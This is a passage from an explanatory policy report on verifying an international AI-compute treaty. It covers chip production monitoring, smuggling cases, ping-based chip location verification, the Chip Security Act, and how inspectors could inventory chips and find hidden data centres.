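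Transport is another weak point, because chips are small and valuable. Under the MIRI agreement, governments would give 14 days' notice of any transfer, the coalition's technical body would have to approve it, and inspectors could watch. Inspectors could seal each crate at the plant, as the IAEA does with containers of nuclear material, and check the seal and serial numbers on arrival. Belfield would add random audits and a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Most deliveries would go to a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Location checks would be needed to detect smuggling after delivery.

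Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. The treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors at the gates could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. At a chip plant, inspectors would have to work inside as well, because a van could carry thousands of chips and a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside.

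Many of the inspected plants would be in Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for its chip plants.

### Monitoring production or stopping it

Article VI of the MIRI agreement would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors cannot track, until the technical body accepts the monitoring there. No chip plant has treaty inspectors today, so the article, taken literally, would stop AI chip production everywhere at first unless governments prepared the monitoring in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten think a complete halt is feasible if tracking fails, because there are so few foundries, packaging plants and memory makers.

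Scher and colleagues consider a permanent ban on new AI chips. It would leave no new chips to divert, and other governments would have more warning of a violation as existing chips wore out. But inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they weren't making AI chips, and people would lose the benefits of running permitted AI on new hardware. Governments would also have less reason to join, since legal access to chips is one of the main things the agreement offers them. Scher and colleagues choose monitoring instead because they think it can work, and they don't find the extra warning time clearly worth these drawbacks. A ban would also prevent manufacturers from replacing old chips with treaty-compliant ones.

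The compromise is an optional limit on annual production, which would allow for replacements and modest growth. Though optional, the limit is important. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia alone would add nearly six million chips a year to a world stock of about 20 million, and the new chips are much faster than most of the old ones. If production continued at that rate through a long pause, any state that left the agreement would have far more computing power than when it joined.

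The agreement restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of AI chips. Chip sales between members would normally be allowed, but the chips would be tracked. Equipment sales between members would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. Sales of either to non-members would normally be refused. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many more years. They particularly want to prevent a state from joining the agreement, building up a chip industry and then leaving.

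This rule would let each government veto equipment for the other. The United States could continue to keep EUV machines out of China, and China could block new machines for American factories. A dispute would also affect phones and computers, because the same machines make their processors.

### China's own chip industry

Production is hardest to monitor in China, which is building a separate supply chain. Huawei designs the leading chips, SMIC makes the processors and CXMT is the largest memory manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power will be about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware put deliveries by all Chinese makers in 2025 at 1.65 million chips and reported that Cambricon, one of Huawei's domestic rivals, was aiming for 500,000 in 2026.

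Huawei is far behind Nvidia commercially, but its 2026 chip production would be enough for 55,000 clusters of the largest size that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored.

Outsiders have limited information about China's AI chip production. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used a deliberately high assumption of 800,000, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now also 800,000.

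Much of the uncertainty comes from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM and smuggled in more, and Epoch AI expects the last of that stock to go into chips in 2026. Chinese manufacturers can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips that year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's computing output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei brought forward a training chip by three quarters while admitting that supply could not keep up.

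Inspectors at the Chinese memory plants could therefore limit much of the country's AI chip production, but not all of it. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory similar to that in phones. Scher and colleagues suggest recognising AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM. Inspectors relying on that sign would miss the 950PR, so they would have to examine the processors too.

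A secret factory for the most advanced chips is implausible for now. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a plant would be too large and complex to build covertly. It would also need EUV machines, and Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. However, SMIC already makes 7-nanometre AI processors with older equipment, and a secret plant would need only that equipment to do the same. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own factories and that export controls do not cover all of them. The Decoder reports that Huawei has also launched a company, SiCarrier, to make chipmaking tools. Foreign sellers' records would not include tools made in China, so inspectors would also have to monitor the toolmakers.

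Diverting wafers at a known plant looks easier than hiding a new plant. SemiAnalysis's conservative forecast for SMIC was 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Huawei's phone processors are made with the same family of processes as its AI chips. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950, and each of those chips needs two. If half the dies worked, a wafer would provide processors for 35 chips, or about 17 H100-equivalents. One per cent of SMIC's advanced wafers would then be enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, if the cheater could also get the memory and packaging.

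To avoid the kind of gap that Iraq exploited, inspectors at SMIC would have to account for every advanced wafer, including those for phones. China would have to give foreigners extensive access to one of its most strategically important companies.

As algorithms improve and dangerous training needs fewer chips, a small secret factory would become more useful and easier to build. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect such a factory to be easier to find than a hidden data centre with enough computing power to break the same limit, so they think the search for hidden data centres would fail before controls on factories did.

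### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a system that could start without China. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the most advanced AI and check whether governments enforced them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield models this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards.

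Belfield sets out four phases. Members would first give chips unique identities and register them, and then add a chain of custody and random audits. Next they would require security features in the chips, such as location verification. They would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last phase. The essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement would need few founding members. Importers would find it hard to avoid the controls by stockpiling, because chips become outdated quickly and anyone competing at the frontier has to keep buying.

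MIRI's agreement would stop large training runs everywhere and put factories in every member state under inspection. Belfield's would let compliant states continue to train frontier models, and it wouldn't limit how many chips its members make. It could spread common rules among countries that import chips, but it could not enforce a global pause, because a state with its own chip industry could stay outside and keep training. Its first two phases would still help a later pause by creating the registry and the audits before governments had agreed to one.

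Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and the growth of rival chip industries. He replies that export controls already create these incentives, and that the countries seeking self-sufficiency are years or decades away from it. He also expects complaints that the system divides the world into countries that may have the technology and countries that may not, as critics say of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

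The proposal also depends on the suppliers continuing to restrict sales. Belfield thought they would, because both main American parties supported the controls. In December 2025, however, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. McGuire calculated that selling three million H200s to China in 2026 would probably give it more computing power than its own industry could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029.

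## Checking where sold chips are

An agreement's inspectors would need to know where each chip goes after it leaves the factory. The closest precedent is the US effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Smugglers have evaded it on a large scale. They took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

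### How chips reach China

Chip designers often sell through intermediaries. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to a data centre, and any of them can send it somewhere else. In a typical scheme, a company outside China orders the servers and ships them on to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also traced restricted chips through university purchases and transhipment in South-East Asia. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so dealers inside China can advertise them.

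In the largest US case, prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that this hardware included about 80,000 chips. The indictment is explicit about only part of the sum, alleging that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. A much smaller case, involving the company Hao Global, ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s.

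Investigators are also looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he conceded at the same hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

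Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips in total had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the first, it added up the alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then scaled up the result, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the real total, a share based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips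 each might sell, which gave 700,000.

Two earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI also took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

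The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers abroad. It has very few people for this work, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Several researchers and members of Congress therefore want the chips to provide evidence of their location.

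### Timing a signal

Someone who has moved a chip to a forbidden country will lie about it. A useful method has to withstand an owner with a strong motive to fake the result, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, emphasises. The leading candidate is ping-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

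1. The manufacturer puts a different private key in each chip and records the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular key.
5. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

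The calculation is

**D = V × (T − P) ÷ 2**

D is the maximum distance, V is the speed of the signal, T is the round-trip time and P is the shortest time in which the chip can produce a signature. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and the signing time is negligible, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the 1,500 km limit, because a smuggler might have a microwave or satellite link faster than fibre.

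Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a signal takes about 17 milliseconds to go there and back. If a chip sends a valid reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen, whatever equipment its owner bought. Showing that a chip hasn't crossed a nearby border requires faster replies. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a reply that takes a full millisecond to reach a server there would not quite prove that the chip was still in Vietnam. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around the server, and with several servers the chip must be where the circles overlap.

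The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. Making it seem nearer would require the signal to travel faster than light or the chip to sign the random number before receiving it. Putting an ordinary computer near the server to relay messages to a chip in China doesn't help either, since the messages still have to travel to the chip and back.

This location check depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracts the key can load it into a cheap computer beside the landmark. That computer will sign every challenge promptly while the chip works in another country, and the server cannot detect the substitution. Preventing this requires a chip designed to protect its key even from an attacker who can examine it in a laboratory.

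A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow or missing reply proves little. The chip might be in China, or its data centre might have a congested network or a power failure. Repeating the test helps with congestion, because the verifier can use the fastest of many replies. Missing replies are harder to interpret. If one chip in a thousand were offline on a given day for innocent reasons, a system covering the world's 20 million AI chips would raise 20,000 alarms a day. Many would come from the same few buildings, but somebody would still have to decide which alarms warranted a visit.

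### The CSET comparison

The most thorough assessment of the alternatives is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether it is accurate and secure against cheating, and whether regulators can repeat it and verify the result. Only ping-based verification and physical inspections met all four criteria.

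The others failed on security, and some on verifiability or accuracy as well. A GPS receiver can be fed false satellite signals, and an owner can disguise the network a chip is connected to. A chip that its owner mails to an inspector could have come from anywhere. Video of a server rack does not show whether the servers are real, and inventory software is only as accurate as what the company enters.

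The team compared the two remaining methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and rates of diversion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET's companion piece on costs recommends a ping system with a small number of physical inspections, mainly to follow up alarms.

| Method | Cost | Precision | Resistance to cheating |
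|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | Servers and software at the start, then little for each extra chip | About 20 miles (32 km) at best | Good while the chip's key is secret |
| On-site audits | Staff and travel for every visit | The exact building, rack and serial number | Good if the visit is a surprise and the inspector tests the hardware |
| Company reports | Lowest | Whatever address the company gives | Depends on the company's honesty |

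*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) attributes the 20-mile figure to CSET. At that accuracy, pings cannot reliably distinguish nearby data centres from one another. Even 20-mile accuracy requires very fine timing, because an error of a third of a millisecond corresponds to about 32 km (20 miles) of fibre.

An audit can find the expected number of servers and still miss smuggling. *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the British security institute BISI, describes smugglers passing inspections with non-functional replica servers while the real ones go elsewhere. A genuine server can also be moved the day after the inspection. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent its own staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. An inspector could detect replicas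 by sending each chip a challenge on the spot. Regular pings would help detect later moves by showing roughly when a chip stopped answering from the right area.

Company reports are useful because they state where each chip is supposed to be, so that a ping can confirm it. But a seller has a financial reason not to scrutinize a good customer too closely. When a chip has changed hands several times, it may also be unclear who should report it missing. The CSET team would make one body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing every chip's intended location and checking it. The team would have a third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

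CSET concludes that a ping system would cost a significant but manageable amount, produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the system's shortcomings are serious and have had too little attention. One of them is that a company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet while the chip passes every location test. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats checking a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks, and timed signals check only location.

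The cost comparison is also specific to export controls, where the goal is to find the most smuggled chips for the money. An inspector who needs to be nearly certain that no chips are missing from a particular building would still have to go there.

### Tests on real chips

The method does not always need new hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration shows that the chip can respond and that the delay can be measured, but not how well the system would withstand an attack by a smuggler.

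Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia said the tool covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is about 0.5% of the world's AI chips.

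Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chip models it covers. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. Epoch AI estimates that most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the older Hopper generation, so the tool would have done little about them. The H100 demonstration suggests that some older chips could still take part in a timing test.

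Customers also use Fleet Intelligence to prove a chip's location during BIS audits. A dishonest cloud company will have chips that do not report, and these will go unnoticed unless someone compares the reports with a full list of the chips Nvidia sold. Huang's written testimony acknowledged that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as regular location checks through a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill's supporters in the House include Bill Foster, a Democrat.

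The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those of the original:

| Requirement | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule for reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
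| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms on chips | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

In the slowest case, chips would not need the stronger mechanisms until about four years after the Act became law, though the Commerce Department could act sooner. Rehman, a blogger who supports an AI pause, suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines, but offers no direct evidence.

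The March text lets the department choose the mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits", so pings are not required. Rehman objects that a company that can predict an audit has time to move incriminating equipment, and that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, since it covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

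The industry opposed the bill, but Nvidia privately told Foster that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a November 2026 MIT Technology Review article summarised by Newsroom America. Nvidia also requires customers to run its own location software, which suggests that it thinks such software is useful.

By then the Act was part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, giving them the last approval they needed. House Republicans released the text on 8 December with three chip measures in it, and the House could vote within days, according to the Reuters report *US House set to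 consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, names the Chip Security Act as one of the three. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines.

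### Trackers and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that lets an outsider spy on or control it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for legal sale in China. The regulator pointed to American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. It argued that hackers and hostile states would find any secret control a manufacturer built in.

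Weeks later Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers would divert. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* summarises the story, which cites two people with direct knowledge and says the authorities tracked only shipments under investigation. The trackers were unrelated to the chips' firmware, but they gave Chinese buyers a reason to doubt American assurances about what the shipments contained.

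When Congress moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing also made a broader complaint, denouncing them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Supporters of the Act think the backdoor objection confuses locating a chip with seeing what is on it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that location software would confirm a chip's approximate region without letting anyone see its models, data or computations. It adds that chip operators already collect much more revealing information, such as each GPU's power use and temperature.

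That is a fair description of a ping. The server sends a random number, and the signature that comes back shows only which key signed it and how quickly. But a buyer has to trust that the firmware does only this, and the manufacturer can change the firmware with an update. The 2024 IAPS report also suggests a plausible next step, in which regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips found in a forbidden place. Nvidia's warning about kill switches applies much better to that proposal than to location checks alone. Publishing the location code and letting buyers test it would reduce some of the suspicion, though a buyer would still need a way to confirm that the chip runs the published version.

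### When the chip's owner is a state

When the United States looks for chips under export controls, the holders have never agreed to be checked, but under a treaty the other government would have agreed. It could let inspectors into its data centres, order companies to keep their chips connected and make it a crime to sell a chip without recording the sale. These measures would make audits far more useful than they are against smugglers. But a government that decided to cheat would also be a much more capable opponent than a smuggler.

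Enforcing a treaty would also require a stricter standard of success. BIS aims to disrupt large smuggling rings and does not expect to stop every shipment. The Hao Global case is minor by that standard, but its 1,776 H100s, run together at 40 per cent of full speed, would need only about 16 days to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP that the MIRI agreement forbids.

Timed signals are also better suited to export controls, where the question is whether a chip is in China, than to a treaty, where inspectors would need to know whether it is in the building its government declared. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about twice the area of Greater London, so a state could move chips to an unmonitored building across the city without failing a test. Location checks could show that a declared chip had not gone far, but inspectors would have to confirm that it was in the declared building by reading serial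 numbers and challenging chips in person.

Even that accuracy requires a landmark server nearby. Beijing is about 950 km from Seoul, so a server in South Korea could at best place a chip in Beijing within a circle that includes much of north-eastern China and part of Japan. The useful servers would be in China, where the authorities could get to them. Someone who secretly moved a landmark server next to a hidden data centre would make the chips there appear to be in the right place. To detect this, inspectors could seal the servers and have them time signals to one another, since a server that had been moved a long way would take too long to reply to the servers it used to be near.

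Private keys would be the most serious weakness. A smuggler might lack the equipment to extract a key from a modern chip, but a state laboratory might have it. A state that makes its own chips could more easily keep a copy of each key at the factory. Inspectors would therefore need to be present when Huawei's chips receive their keys, or both sides would need to accept that the chips' design cannot reveal them. China would have the same worry about Nvidia's chips in American data centres.

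CSET's suggestion of a contractor certified by BIS would not work after this change either. China is unlikely to accept answers from a system that the US Commerce Department controls, and the United States would not accept one run by Beijing. The two governments could operate the servers jointly, or each could run its own and compare results. Either way, each would learn where the other's chips are, which is sensitive if some are used for military work.

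The Chip Security Act could supply some of the initial records for such a system. Its March text allows the Commerce Department to keep a register of the location and user of every advanced chip that the United States exports. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. The register would leave out the chips in American data centres, which are the ones China would ask about.

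## Accounting for existing chips and finding undeclared ones

Location checks work only on chips that have been registered. Most of the world's 20 million AI chips left the factory before anyone kept a register, so an agreement would have to begin with an inventory. Each government would declare the chips on its territory, and inspectors would compare the declarations with what manufacturers had sold, then search for any chips that were missing.

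### The opening inventory

Article V of the MIRI agreement requires governments to gather nearly all AI chips, including every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Most chips would stay where they are, because inspectors would come to the large data centres, which would keep their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a larger data centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

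MIRI wants the chips gathered because today's chips lack the security features inspectors would need to supervise them remotely. Gathered chips are also easier to switch off, or to destroy if a government persistently breaks the agreement. The AI Futures Project also sees an advantage in chips being easy to destroy. Its Plan A calls for the United States and China to enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed.

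Each government would do most of the searching on its own territory, overseen by international inspectors. It could order anyone with more than 16 H100s to report them, check distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and have the police investigate people it suspects of hiding chips. This should work well if the government wants its companies' chips found. But if the government is hiding chips, the other parties can put little trust in its search and need evidence it doesn't control.

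Inspectors might locate the large data centres within days or weeks. Moving chips from small clusters to monitored sites would take longer, partly because those sites might need new buildings. Scher and colleagues describe a way to introduce their agreement in stages, and governments could stage the inventory too. For example, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have ten days to declare, and those with more than 10,000 might have another thirty days. One precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. However, staging the inventory would give owners of small sites several weeks' warning, enough time to move a few thousand chips elsewhere.

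Once the declarations are in, the search for hidden chips starts with a subtraction:

**Missing = Made − Declared − Scrapped**

"Made" is the number of chips manufacturers have ever produced, "declared" is the number inspectors have confirmed, and "scrapped" is the number owners have thrown away. A small error in any of these counts matters, because one per cent of 20.2 million chips is 202,000, enough for twenty hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

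The manufacturers' records should give a good estimate of how many chips were made, particularly if they list serial numbers. Inspectors can check the declared chips by sampling. If 1 per cent of them are dummies, an inspector who tests 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), so a government can't safely pad its declaration with thousands of fakes.

Scrapped chips are the hardest to verify. Before the agreement, nobody had a reason to keep proof that a chip had failed, so a government could explain away missing chips by saying they had failed and been recycled. Inspectors could compare the claimed losses with failure rates for the same model in other countries. That would expose a government that claimed to have lost half its H100s, but probably not one that exaggerated its losses by 2 per cent.

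The Megaspeed case in Epoch AI's smuggling study was a small trial of this method. It showed that about 50,000 chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

### What the public record contains

Koopmanschap and Barten use the best public figures, from Epoch AI, to judge how many chips could be hidden. They start from a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

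Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres gives the locations of facilities that house about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 per cent. Epoch AI found candidate sites in public sources and earlier studies, then confirmed the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for very large sites, so an inspectorate with legal powers should be able to locate far more than 15 per cent of the chips. The inspectorate would still start without a public address for about 17 million chips, but it could ask the owners of most of them, who are known.

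These totals go out of date quickly, since Nvidia alone was expected to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. A more recent source, the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), has data up to 1 October and counts Nvidia chips cluster by cluster. Its figures for national supercomputers are exact because governments publish them, but its figures for large companies are based on estimates and announced commitments.

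The index also shows what the rules for declarations would have to settle. It separates chips that are running from those being installed and those only announced. It lists each chip under its owner or operator and puts renters on a separate chart to avoid double counting. Without common rules like these, inspectors could be unable to add up two governments' declarations, even if both were honest.

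An inventory of chips by location would understate what Chinese developers can use, because they also rent chips abroad. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, would appear in Malaysia's declaration. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Inspectors would therefore need to record each chip's user as well as its owner and address.

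Smuggled chips pose a separate problem because declaring one could incriminate the people who supplied it. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, while analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* put the number at up to 1.5 million. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for the suppliers, or many of these chips would stay undeclared even if Beijing wanted them declared.

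Outsiders can trace some chips without anyone's permission. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips in China by combining Chinese government records with South-East Asian trade data and company registrations. But this method depends on what governments publish. A government preparing to cheat could stop publishing purchase records, though doing so suddenly would attract attention.

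Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so untraced chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is sound for a private group that has bought chips quietly, but less convincing for a government, which could order a well-known company to hand over 200,000 of its chips and report them as scrapped. Those chips would come from the 15.7 million whose owners are known.

### What a satellite can see

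A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what this equipment looks like at three sizes of data centre, to find the size below which no one could identify the building from above.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. The computers fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts and is normally found at much bigger buildings, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

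A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a pad beside the building, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units look like the air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

There is little evidence that satellites can reliably find the largest of these three sizes. It comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to identify which buildings are data centres. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the test included. If there were ten, the program could plausibly have recognised them all even with a true detection rate of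 75 or 80 per cent.

They also give no false-alarm rate, which determines how much work a search creates. If inspectors ran such a program over a million buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have a thousand innocent sites to rule out. They could manage that over a year with good follow-up methods, but not in the few days that a large hidden site needs for a forbidden training run. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming any finds with other evidence.

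They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 depends on this one analysis, which shows that a site of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public study reflects, so the figure could be too pessimistic.

It could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner who wanted to hide it could put it underground or inside a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners took such measures, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe their treatment of concealment as under-investigated. They also left out consumer graphics cards and did not examine how the United States and China would check each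 other's domestic searches.

As chips become more efficient, hidden sites will be harder to find by satellite. Satellites detect a site's heat, and newer chips do more computation per watt. If a new chip does twice the work of an H100 for the same power, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000 and give off the same heat. Controls at the factory would help by keeping the newest chips out of hidden sites, so that a violator would have to use older chips that give off more heat for the same computation.

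### Power records and other signals

A data centre uses almost as much electricity at night as during the day, while most commercial buildings use much less outside working hours. Inspectors could therefore search a utility's records for customers with large, steady demand. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also fit that pattern. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, each drawing up to 500 megawatts.

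A search for sites that use at least 10 megawatts would produce a list short enough to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, though it probably misses some in China and some that companies run for themselves. At a threshold of 1 megawatt, the list would also include cold-storage warehouses and large hotels. At 100 kilowatts, it would include millions of ordinary electricity customers in the United States alone.

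Electricity records have to come from the utility, and a government that owns the utility can alter them. A cheat can also avoid the grid by generating its own power. That used to be unusual enough to raise suspicion, but American policy now encourages data centres to supply their own electricity, so a private power plant may soon look normal.

Power records are most useful when combined with satellite images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 megawatts warrants an inspection, and neither source alone would have singled it out. However, both methods fail if a site is underground and has its own generator. Combining the detection rates of separate methods as if they were independent would therefore overstate the chance of catching a determined government.

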